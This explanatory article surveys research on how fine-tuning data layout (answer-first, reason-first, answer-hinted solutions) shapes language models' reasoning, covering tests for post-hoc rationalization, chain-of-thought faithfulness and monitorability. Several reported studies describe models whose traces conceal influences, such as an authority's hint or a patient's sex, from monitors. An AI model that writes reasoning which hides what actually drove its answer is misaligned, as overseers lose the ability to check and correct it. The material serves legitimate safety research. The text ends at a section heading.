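# How the layout of worked examples in fine-tuning data shapes a model's reasoning habits

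## How fine-tuning on worked examples works, and how rationalizing is detected

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this reasoning (called a reasoning trace or chain of thought) to learn how the model reached its answer and to catch mistakes or misconduct. A model can learn a way of reasoning from worked examples, which are problems paired with written solutions that the model learns to reproduce. Whoever prepares the solutions chooses their layout: whether the answer comes first or last, how the steps are arranged, how long the solution is, and whether it ends at the answer or continues with a check.

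A model trained on solutions that open with the answer could learn to write reasoning that justifies an answer it has already chosen, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model reasons before or after it makes a choice. The written reasoning alone won't show which came first, just as a pupil who copies the answer from the back of the book and then fills in the working may hand in the same page as one who solved the problem.

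### What training does with a worked example

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next; it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, fix those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text and adjusts its weights further on chosen target texts. For a question q and a target made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the training lowers this loss, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, use for reasoning data:

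L = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes SFT as a per-token update with the same loss as the earlier training on general text, except that it leaves out the question's tokens, so the model learns to write solutions but not questions.

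The SFT loss adds up one term per token, so a short answer gets very little weight. In a forty-token solution to an arithmetic problem, the answer may take up one token, and the other thirty-nine terms concern the wording and order of everything else. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) averages the sum over the length of the text, which doesn't change that proportion. SFT therefore strongly trains the model to reproduce the layout, whatever else it teaches.

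The solutions may come from people or from another model. Training a student model on text written by a teacher model, or by an earlier copy of itself, is called distillation. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) prompted a larger model for a rationale on each question, joined the rationale to the correct label, and fine-tuned a small model on the result. With fixed texts like these, whoever assembles the data controls the layout completely. A newer variant, on-policy distillation, uses the teacher's token probabilities to score attempts the student writes itself, so the layout starts out as the student's own. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use this variant.

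Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains a model on its own writing. The model produces whole responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes SFT on half of a mathematics dataset, followed by RL on the other half. In the RL stage, a response earned 5 points for having a thinking tag, 5 for having an answer tag, 20 for containing the right answer anywhere and 100 for having it in the proper place. This score rewards the format and the right answer but doesn't directly constrain the sentences between the thinking tags, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce every sentence of a worked example.

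### Two ways to split a solution

Write r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability of the whole solution splits in two ways:

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

P(r, a | q) = P(a | q) · P(r | q, a)

A model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the order of the reasoning and the answer in a worked example affects what it learns. For a question q, reasoning r and answer a, reason-first solutions train P(r | q) and P(a | q, r), while answer-first solutions train P(a | q) and P(r | q, a). Each pair multiplies to the same joint probability, P(r, a | q), but the training tasks are different. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, write out both as training objectives and call them pre-thinking and post-thinking.

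In the answer-first split, the factor for the answer does not include the rationale r, because the model picks its answer before writing any reasoning. Scrambling the explanation, or stopping the model before it starts explaining, would leave the answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues rejected the layout because, "by design", the rationale has no effect on the decision. During training, however, the explanation's tokens add to the loss and so change the weights that later produce answers. Explanations can therefore improve a student's answers in general, even though the explanation it writes for a particular question has no effect on its answer to that question.

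Reason-first training allows the answer to depend on the reasoning, since P(a | q, r) is conditioned on r, but the loss doesn't require it to. The weights could make P(a | q, r) equal to P(a | q) for every r. Ordinary training data pairs each question with reasoning that leads to the right answer, so a model that gets the answer from the question can reach the same loss as one that gets it from the last line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues call getting the answer from the question a reasoning shortcut. To prevent it, they had the teacher write reasoning towards a wrong answer and trained the student to give that answer when it received that reasoning, so that the question alone no longer determined the target.

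The formula also doesn't show another way reason-first writing can go wrong. After reading q, the model's internal state may already carry an answer, and that answer may shape the reasoning that follows. The reasoning then leads properly to a, and changing it might even change a, although the answer was selected before the model wrote any reasoning.

Researchers differ on whether a model's answer should depend on its reasoning. Chen and colleagues, who want accurate answers from small models, treat this dependence as a defect because small models make mistakes and a reason-first layout passes each one on to the answer. They put the answer first instead, at least for questions simple enough to need no working. Wang and colleagues want rationales a reader can rely on, so they treat independence as the defect.

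### One problem in five layouts

Suppose there are 3 boxes of 12 pencils, and someone gives 5 pencils away. How many are left? A worked example could present the solution in any of these ways.

| Layout | Target solution |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Answer: 31. |
| Reason-first | Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils. Giving away 5 leaves 31. Answer: 31. |
| Answer-first | Answer: 31. Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils, and giving away 5 leaves 31. |
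| Reason-first, but naming 31 at the start | This should come to 31. Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils. Giving away 5 leaves 31. Answer: 31. |
| Reason-first, with checking after 31 | Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils. Giving away 5 leaves 31. Check: 31 and 5 make 36, which is three twelves. Answer: 31. |

The solution that names 31 at the start has reasoning followed by an answer line, so a filter that looked only at the position of the answer line would classify it as reason-first. By the factorization, though, it behaves like answer-first, because the model has to produce the opening 31 from the question alone. Some researchers measure such cases with an answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. In the layout with checking, everything after the first 31 is reflection, meaning reasoning that continues past a first candidate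 answer. This reflection could have overturned the 31, but here it only confirms it.

### Tests for rationalizing

Two of the standard tests date from 2023, when *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, applied them to a 175-billion-parameter assistant at the AI company Anthropic. In one test, they cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, asked for a final answer each time, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full trace. With the reason-first pencil solution, one might keep only the sentence about 36 pencils. If the model then answers 36 instead of 31, the missing sentence affected its answer. If it answers 31 with no reasoning at all, it didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10%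 of the time on three sets of school science questions.

A matching early answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can produce 31 at some point without having settled on it. The request for an answer also gives the model a little extra computation in which to work one out, as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out about their own version of the test in *Reasoning Theater*.

In the other test from 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of a trace with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest, and checked whether the answer changed. Suppose the pencil solution now begins with three boxes holding 38 pencils. An answer of 33 means the model followed the text. An answer of 31 is ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the reasoning or corrected the error. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, add that perhaps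 a model should keep a correct answer despite a planted mistake, even though doing so counts as unfaithful.

A model that changes its answer when its reasoning is replaced may not have needed the original reasoning. Cox and colleagues distinguish removing the reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, from replacing it with reasoning that supports the wrong answer, which tests whether text can override the answer the model would otherwise have given. On a task about spotting anachronisms, all five of their models mostly kept their answers after removal but changed them more than half the time after substitution.

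Measuring the answer's probability before any reasoning doesn't require altering the trace. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, give a procedure for multiple-choice medical questions. They let the model write its full solution and note its final option, right or wrong. Then they append "The answer is (" to the bare question and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They repeat this after each step of the solution. Their "lock step" is the earliest point after which the final option stays ahead by a margin of 0.5 until the end. If the model rationalizes in the simple sense of choosing its answer first, the final option should have a high probability before the reasoning starts and lock early, and its probability shouldn't dip far in the middle.

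In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) plot a similar measure as a line across the reasoning steps. They treat a flat line as a sign of rationalizing but not proof, because the trace may accurately describe how the model got its answer without changing that answer any further.

The remaining test predicts the answer from internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Cox and colleagues recorded activations on yes-or-no questions at the last token before the reasoning (the colon after "Let's think step by step"). They averaged the activations separately for cases that ended in yes and cases that ended in no, then subtracted the no average from the yes average. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new case that points along it should end in yes. A simple classifier like this is called a probe. A probe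 alone shows only that the information is present, so to test whether the direction affects the answer, they added it to the activations while the model was writing and counted how many answers changed, using random directions of equal size for comparison.

Even then, a probe may be reading the information a model needs to write the next candidate's name, rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, fitted two probes at the token just before a trace first named a wrong candidate. On a synthetic puzzle with Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time. The probe for the eventual answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. But with a larger Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, the eventual answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate. The task, the model and the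 type of probe all changed together, so Han and colleagues can't say why.

Layout can distort any of these measurements. When a model writes its answer before its explanation, cutting the explanation can't change the answer, simply because the answer comes first. When a trace opens by naming 31, the model can still copy that number after most truncations, or after an error is inserted into the multiplication. A probe applied just before such a trace can't distinguish an answer the model has settled on from a word it is about to write. For the checking layout, a suitable test is to insert a wrong candidate, such as 33, immediately before the check and see whether the check corrects it. If an experiment uses a single test to compare layouts, the differences it finds may reflect how well the test works on each layout.

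### Dependence, faithfulness and monitorability

The tests bear on three properties that discussions of reasoning traces often conflate. Causal dependence is how much changing or removing the reasoning changes the answer. Faithfulness is how well the trace describes what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as reliance on a hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the same distinctions. Some researchers instead define faithfulness as causal dependence, so the result of a truncation test can be misreported as evidence about honesty.

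Suppose the pencil problem includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 41, and the model writes that three boxes make 36 and that adding the 5 gives 41. If the model would have answered 31 without this reasoning, its answer depends on the trace. The trace is still unfaithful, because it leaves out the professor's remark. It is monitorable for the mistaken addition, which a reader who has the question can see immediately, but not for the professor's influence, which the reader cannot detect from the trace.

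Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, with a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata, and looked at cases where the cue had changed the model's answer. Traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model, often led it step by step towards the suggested answer without acknowledging the cue, so the model depended on traces that were not faithful. Some traces from QwQ-32B, which had been through RL, openly credited the cue, although the answer's probability had been high and steady from the start. Those traces were faithful, at least about the cue, but the model depended little on them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a broader measure than whether a trace mentions a cue. It tests how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered versions of the question.

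One might still hope that dependence brings monitorability with it: if the model can't reach the answer without writing its reasoning down, the important things ought to be on the page. Emmons and colleagues argued along these lines in 2025. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for a counterexample in hard classification tasks. They count the reasoning as necessary when the model, answering directly, would give the target answer with a probability below 1%. To estimate how often a detail of the prompt matters, they compare how often the model gives the target answer with the detail present (p₁₁) and absent (p₀₁), and compute

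R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

If a model reached the right diagnosis 80% of the time when it had the patient's sex and 60% of the time when it didn't, R would be 0.25, and sex would have influenced at least a quarter of the correct responses. In a monitorable set of traces, that influence should appear at least as often. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses for which reasoning was necessary, but this influence almost never appeared in the traces.

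This may happen because the model needs written steps for one part of the job, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but can use the other detail in a single pass through the network without writing anything about it. The result concerns rates, so it doesn't establish that any particular trace is a rationalization. It also assumes that a detail with a sizeable effect is a key factor that the trace should mention. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work where a behaviour requires a long, unbroken run of computation devoted to it, so they disagree with Emmons and colleagues about which kind of necessity is enough for monitoring to work.

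Monitorability also depends on who reads the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, and the reference answer. For the main model studied, the jury labeled 42% of the analyses exactly right, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Two people given the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the materials contained information that the jury missed. In a second study, on questions with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so it is unclear whether the reasoning contributed anything.

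### What layout could be doing

If a model keeps writing its answer first after fine-tuning, the explanation that follows didn't produce that answer. The open question is how fine-tuning on a layout affects the model's reasoning habits, including when it writes its reasoning first.

Layout might determine the habit. Answer-first data would then produce rationalizing on easy and hard questions alike, and reason-first data would reliably prevent it. Layout might instead be one of several influences, in which case test results should vary with the layout, the difficulty of the question, the size of the model and its earlier training. Or layout might change only the appearance of the response. The answer 31 would then move from the first line to the last, but its probability before any reasoning would not change.

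## Training on answers alone, or with the explanation after the answer

The simplest worked example is a question followed by only an answer, such as "Answer: 31". People often fine-tune a model for a particular job on such examples because answers are much easier to collect than written-out reasoning. The examples give the model no reasoning to imitate, but it may still have to reason later, because a user asks it to or because its developers had already trained it to reason by default.

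### Fine-tuning on bare answers

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) or school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). They trained the models on answers alone, except on GSM8K, where this failed to raise accuracy, so they used the dataset's written steps instead. Afterwards they asked each model to reason step by step before answering. All three models solved fewer GSM8K problems than before fine-tuning, and the small Llama model generally lost more accuracy than GPT-4.

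To measure causal dependence, they used the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues, cutting each trace after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. They also replaced the later steps with filler dots. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, the Llama model usually kept its answer more often, so the later steps mattered less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. GPT-4's dependence on the later steps had little room to fall, because it was already low outside arithmetic.

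It is tempting to read the Llama result as a model that learned to decide first and rationalize afterwards, but a sample trace suggests something duller. Asked about a man with a painful eye, the fine-tuned model wrote, step after step, that pain and blurry vision are serious and need immediate attention. Cutting the second half of such a trace removes nothing, so the answer stays the same whether or not the model had settled on it early. (The original model's trace was no great loss. It described a photograph that a text-only model can't see, diagnosed herpes simplex, and then picked the option for herpes zoster.)

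The Llama model trained on GSM8K, the only dataset with steps in its targets, kept more of its dependence than the ones trained on MedQA and CosmosQA, as expected if layout mattered. But GSM8K also differs in subject and difficulty, and Lobo and colleagues suspect that the other two datasets need less complex reasoning and led the model to overfit. Separating these explanations would require training on the same questions with and without written steps.

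### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

The models in that experiment wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Newer reasoning models do so by default, in a marked block before the reply. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four of these newer models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions. The target solutions gave a short explanation and then the answer, but had no reasoning block. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty reasoning block that a program can separate from the answer.

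Such data can either omit the reasoning block or include an empty one. In chemistry, the valid reasoning rate of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B fell to 0% with both formats, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Anyone watching only accuracy would have thought the training was going well. Llama-R1-8B's rate also fell to 0% when the block was omitted, but stayed at 71% when it was included but empty. Olmo-3-7B's rate ended at around 60% with either format, and most of its failures were traces that didn't end properly.

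The habit also spread to arithmetic, which the training data didn't cover. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy was 80%. When it wrote a valid trace, it was right 98% of the time. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reason well but had become less likely to start. They may be right, but the problems on which it still reasoned may also have been easier.

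This can happen so fast because, with an empty block, every target begins with the same few tokens to open and close the block, and these are about the easiest thing in the data to learn. One remedy is to leave those tokens out of the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for closing the block at once. This kept Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B reasoning on almost all arithmetic and coding problems, and on many more chemistry questions than before. It did less for Llama-R1-8B, whose valid reasoning rate in chemistry was 62%, better than 0% but below the 71% it kept with ordinary training on empty blocks.

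Another remedy is to fill the block with reasoning from a stronger model, here GPT-5-mini. Llama-R1-8B then wrote valid traces nearly 100% of the time. But Olmo-3-7B did worse than with any other method, at 22% on GSM8K and 24% in chemistry, again mainly because its traces broke off. So including reasoning in the worked examples usually, but not always, preserves the model's reasoning.

A model that leaves the block empty may still be reasoning in its reply. The chemistry targets put an explanation before the answer, and a model that imitates them may do the same, but the valid reasoning rate doesn't count reasoning in the reply. A developer whose monitoring software reads only the block would miss it too. The experiment also provides limited evidence about rationalizing, because the rate measures whether a trace exists, not whether the answer depends on it.

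### Moving the explanation behind the answer

Explanations in the training data can go before the answer or after it. In 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two orders using three student models that are tiny by current standards (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) and three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. A larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote the explanations. The researchers also tested shuffling the words of each explanation before training. The table gives accuracy in percent on one of the datasets, CommonsenseQA.

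| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

For all three students on all three datasets, explanations helped in both positions and helped more after the answer. A student that answers first has no written reasoning to draw on, so Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the explanation helps as an extra training signal rather than as reasoning at test time.

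Shuffling the words of an explanation destroys its argument, yet it lowered the answer-first students' scores by at most three points, which supports this account. The collapse in the explanation-first students' scores is harder to interpret. After training on shuffled explanations, these students have to write a string of scrambled words and then base their answer on it. On QuaRel, where each question has two options and guessing would score about 50%, they scored 33%, 45% and 21%. Bad reasoning doesn't usually put a model that far below chance. A likelier cause is that many responses contained no usable answer, as happened in a related test. When the researchers replaced many of the explanation's words with a mask symbol, explanation-first students often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

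The researchers also tested which words in an explanation help the student. They scored each word by its influence on the answer of a GPT-2 student trained with the explanation first, and kept the top 15 tokens out of an average of 36. Placed after the answer, these fragments worked as well as the full explanations: GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA, and 71.2% with the fragments shuffled. On QuaRel, words that annotators had picked as important helped less (67.1%, against 71.0% for full explanations). Fifteen words that were only similar in meaning to the answer gave 63.8% on CommonsenseQA, hardly better than no explanation. The useful words seem to be those that connect a specific question to its answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, they included "strength", "throw" and "faster".

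GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers also estimated how probable the final answer already was at each one. They used questions that every version of the student got right. The student trained with explanations after the answer gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32 in 80% of these questions. The student trained with explanations first reached the same point by layer 39, and the one trained without explanations reached it by layer 44. The first student seems to have learned to do more of the work internally and in earlier layers, though Wadhwa and colleagues say they haven't fully worked out the mechanism.

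The explanation for the baseball question opens with "The answer is B because", so an example that places it before the answer line looks reason-first but still gives the answer at the start. If many of the explanations began this way, part of the experiment compared two kinds of answer-first layout.

### Carried errors and extra signal

Chen and colleagues made the same swap in 2024 with GPT2-Large and T5-Large as students, GPT-3.5 as the teacher and twelve tasks. For each student, training with the explanation after the answer beat training with the explanation first on nine tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The gap was very large for GPT2-Large on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 56.4% with the explanation after the answer and 35.0% with the explanation first. Training on answers alone gave 52.7%.

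They blame that drop on mistakes carried from the reasoning into the answer. Sometimes a trace starts with the right fact but then goes wrong, and so does the answer. In a plot of the model's attention, which is roughly how much each earlier token feeds into the next one, the reason-first student's answer drew mostly on the explanation and little on the question. This causal dependence is intended, but it lets bad reasoning lead to a wrong answer.

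The two sets of results conflict on whether reason-first training helps at all. On the same dataset and with students from the same family, Wadhwa and colleagues found a gain of four points, while Chen and colleagues found a loss of eighteen. The length of the explanations may be part of the reason. Wadhwa and colleagues' explanations averaged 36 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed up to 300, which gives a small student many more chances to go wrong. The teachers and training settings also differed, so this is a guess.

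Chen and colleagues' account of why explanations help when they come after the answer is less convincing. They argue that a student with a wrong answer will write a strange explanation to justify it, that this explanation will differ sharply from the teacher's, and that the resulting high loss makes training concentrate on hard questions. But in SFT, their training objective conditions the explanation on the correct answer in the target, never on a wrong answer from the student. They did find that the loss was increasingly higher on questions the answer-first student got wrong, though this could simply mean that questions with difficult answers also have difficult explanations.

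A more recent experiment tests the extra-signal account more directly, and on much larger models. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, trained ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on about 3,500 mathematics problems, each with its answer followed by a justification. They computed the loss on the justification only:

L = − Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, and c₁, c₂, … are the tokens of the justification. The training objective has no term for predicting y, so if the model's answers still improve, the improvement must come from learning to explain correct answers.

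Across ten models and nine benchmarks, the trained models beat ordinary direct answering in 82 of 90 comparisons. Gemma-3-12B, for example, went from 16.0% to 24.6% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition. Some of this gain needs no training. When Sin and colleagues only instructed models to state the answer immediately and then justify it, this beat direct answering in 99 of 117 comparisons, which added three commercial models. Training beat this instruction in 66 of 90 comparisons, a fairer test of its effect. The advantage was clearest in mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, training helped only four of the ten models.

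Asking a model to explain its answer can improve the answer even when the explanation comes second. Sin and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model computes information for later tokens while producing the current one. A model that will have to justify its answer may therefore work out some of the justification before it answers. The GPQA score was 35.9% when the instruction asked for a justification, 34.5% when it asked for a confidence rating, and 32.6% when it asked for a summary. This ranking is consistent with the explanation, though the differences are small.

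This work's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 15.6%, makes the effect look larger than it is. On one Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) problem set, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy doubled from 1.4% to 2.9%. On GSM8K, most models moved by less than two points, and several got worse.

### Code, video and images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, built a dataset that keeps the reasoning separate from the program. They found that training on the program first and the reasoning second worked better than the usual reverse order, even though programming seems to call for planning first. The relative improvement was 9.86%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55%. They also found that training with the reasoning first did not significantly improve the code.

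With code, though, a model can do much of its reasoning inside the answer, even when the answer comes before the explanation. A program may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model can use each line when it writes the next. The program names intermediate results, breaks the task into functions and handles cases one by one. The answer to the pencil problem is just the number 31, so a model that writes it first has no room to work through the problem. The result for code therefore doesn't carry over to problems with short answers.

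A model's earlier training also matters. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues varied only the prompt and trained no models. Asking for reasoning before the code raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 13.4 points but significantly lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version. If the effect of reasoning first can reverse within one small model family, a result from a single starting model is weak evidence about the layout in general.

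*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (Singh, Challagundla and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned InternVL2-2B on about 900 video questions that were hard for the model to decide. A 4-billion-parameter version of the same model supplied explanations of at most 20 tokens. Accuracy on CinePile, a set of multiple-choice questions about film clips, rose from 30.3% to 36.3% with answers alone and to 38.3% with explanations after the answers. Most of the gain came from the choice of examples. The explanations added 2 points on CinePile and 1.7 on videos from a different dataset, ActivityNet-QA.

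When Singh and colleagues replaced the explanations with unrelated text of similar length, accuracy fell to 28.0%, below that of the untrained model. This fits the 2024 shuffling results. Scrambled explanations still contain the words that link the question to its answer, and unrelated text doesn't, so the student seems to need the right words but not a readable argument. Singh and colleagues have weaker evidence against the reason-first layout. They say it made the student worse and biased it towards the last option, E, but they give no accuracy figure. The bias also looks more like trouble with the format than faulty reasoning.

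All of these experiments trained a separate student for each layout. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) instead asked the same model for both orders and changed nothing else in the prompt. They used two models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. One task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Before fine-tuning, Qwen handled contradictions much better when the explanation came first. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. On harder questions about everyday scenes, Qwen also did somewhat better with the explanation first, but LLaVA did ten points worse, a difference of only seven questions out of 70.

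They then fine-tuned both models on every example in both orders, with the same explanation each time. In the picture-and-sentence task, Qwen's F1 score for contradictions rose to 87.4 with the explanation first and 88.4 with the answer first. Answer-first now scored one to five points higher for all three labels and both models. Fine-tuning had removed the advantage of reasoning first, at least for judgments that a model can make without working through steps. Because the training mixed the two orders, the experiment doesn't show the effect of training on either one alone. Sin and colleagues mention two other studies of vision tasks in which answer-first training did worse than training with no reasoning, so it doesn't reliably help on these tasks either.

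Liang and colleagues also measured how often the two orders led to the same answer, and they treat agreement as a sign that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. For Qwen's contradictions, agreement rose from 58% to 94% with fine-tuning. But a model that ignores its explanation would also give the same answer in both orders. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA nearly always chose the first of two images, regardless of the caption. On the version of the task where the second image was correct, its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 0.8%. High agreement shows only that the order made little difference to the answer, and the model may have reasoned in both orders or in neither.

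### Which layout suits which task, and what the reader loses

For small students and questions that need one piece of knowledge or one look at a picture, putting the answer first usually works as well as putting the reasoning first, or better. Writing the reasoning first gives such a student more chances to make mistakes without giving it anything it needs. Stopping after the answer also saves computation, and Chen and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 50 times.

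Putting the reasoning first matters more on problems with several dependent steps, although the 2024 evidence for this is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. They credit reason-first training with an irreplaceable advantage on complex questions, and GSM8K is one of their main examples. But their two student models scored between 5% and 7% on it in either layout, and putting the reasoning first gained one model about five questions out of 1,319 and the other about two. Results from newer models are much stronger evidence. Qwen3.5-27B, trained to justify its answers afterwards, solved 47.5% of GSM8K in the experiments of Sin and colleagues. Twist and colleagues found that the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 98% right when it wrote a valid trace first. The models and conditions differ, so the gap doesn't measure the layout's effect, but its size is hard to explain except by the missing reasoning.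 None of the models trained by Sin and colleagues reached 12% on the harder HMMT problems, and the researchers accept that such problems may still call for reasoning before the answer.

Since the best layout depends on the question, Chen and colleagues also built a student that selects a layout for each question. They trained one model on each layout, labeled every training question with the layout whose model fitted the target solution better, and then trained a small extra module to predict the label. With GPT2-Large, the combined student beat or matched both single-layout students on all twelve tasks. It answered "Is Christmas celebrated during winter?" immediately but reasoned first about whether a hundred thousand cat pictures would fit on an early iPhone. It also reasoned first about whether ontology requires a scalpel, so its choices did not fully match human judgments of difficulty.

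None of this helps someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. As Wang and colleagues objected in 2023, nothing guarantees that an explanation written after the answer is faithful. It might be accurate by luck, or because the computation that chose the answer also shapes the explanation, but training only pushes the text to resemble the teacher's. One of the answer-first students of Chen and colleagues wrongly decided that Nicole Kidman would be a poor choice to play the comic-book character Psylocke, and explained that the character is male-dominated, although Psylocke is a woman. The fine-tuned LLaVA model correctly said that some orange airport vehicles were for air traffic, but then explained that they carry passengers, which would have led a reader who trusted the explanation to reject the correct answer.

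Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a student can learn to take the answer straight from the question, and the teacher's explanations may be poor to begin with. When Wang and colleagues checked 100 explanations by GPT-3, 42 added no information to the question and 37 failed to justify the answer. They therefore changed how the teacher writes. Besides the usual probability of each token t, the teacher took into account how much more likely the token became with the correct answer a* in the prompt than with a wrong or empty one, a′:

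G(t) = log [P(t | q, a*) / P(t | q, a′)]

The full formula also conditions on the examples in the prompt and the preceding tokens. With wrong answers as the contrast, human raters thought 63% of the explanations supported the answer, up from 48%. This method also carries risks because the teacher sees the correct answer while writing the explanation.

Wang and colleagues then measured faithfulness by how much a student's explanation helped a second model predict the student's answer. Students scored higher when they had also trained on reasoning towards wrong answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same. This measure wouldn't settle the dispute over layouts, because an explanation written after the answer could make the answer easy to predict without having helped produce it.

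When Wang and colleagues corrected the explanations of their reason-first students, the students' answers improved, and they improved more in the students trained to follow their explanations. Correcting an answer-first student's explanation can't improve its answer in this way, because the answer comes first. A developer who wants a student that people can check and correct like this has to accept less accurate answers on common-sense questions, by about four points for GPT-2 in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues and by over twenty for GPT2-Large in those of Chen and colleagues. On multi-step arithmetic, capable models also get far more answers right when they reason first, so the developer has little reason to train them to answer first.

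## Solutions written by a model that was shown the answer

The reasoning in a worked example often comes from a model that had the correct answer in its prompt, as the teacher model of Wang and colleagues did. The finished solution can look like any other reason-first example, with the steps first and the answer line last. But the model that wrote it could direct the steps toward an answer it already had, and a student model trained on it will have to solve new problems without being given the answer.

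### Why pipelines show the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a model to reason without having people write thousands of solutions. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it attempt every question in a training set. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next round of solutions. This loop eventually stalls because questions the model keeps getting wrong never produce a solution to learn from.

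For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt and asked the model for its reasoning again, a step they called rationalization. For example, they marked "grocery cart" as the correct answer to a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. They removed the hint before training, so the example looked as if the model had solved the question unaided.

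The hints helped. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop, and 72.5% with the loop and hints. On two-digit addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy from below 1% to 32%. On GSM8K, the hints added only 0.6 points, but hinted solutions covered just 0.5% of its training questions. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts until one succeeded, instead of giving hints, made the models worse, because more of the solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

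### What a correctness filter misses

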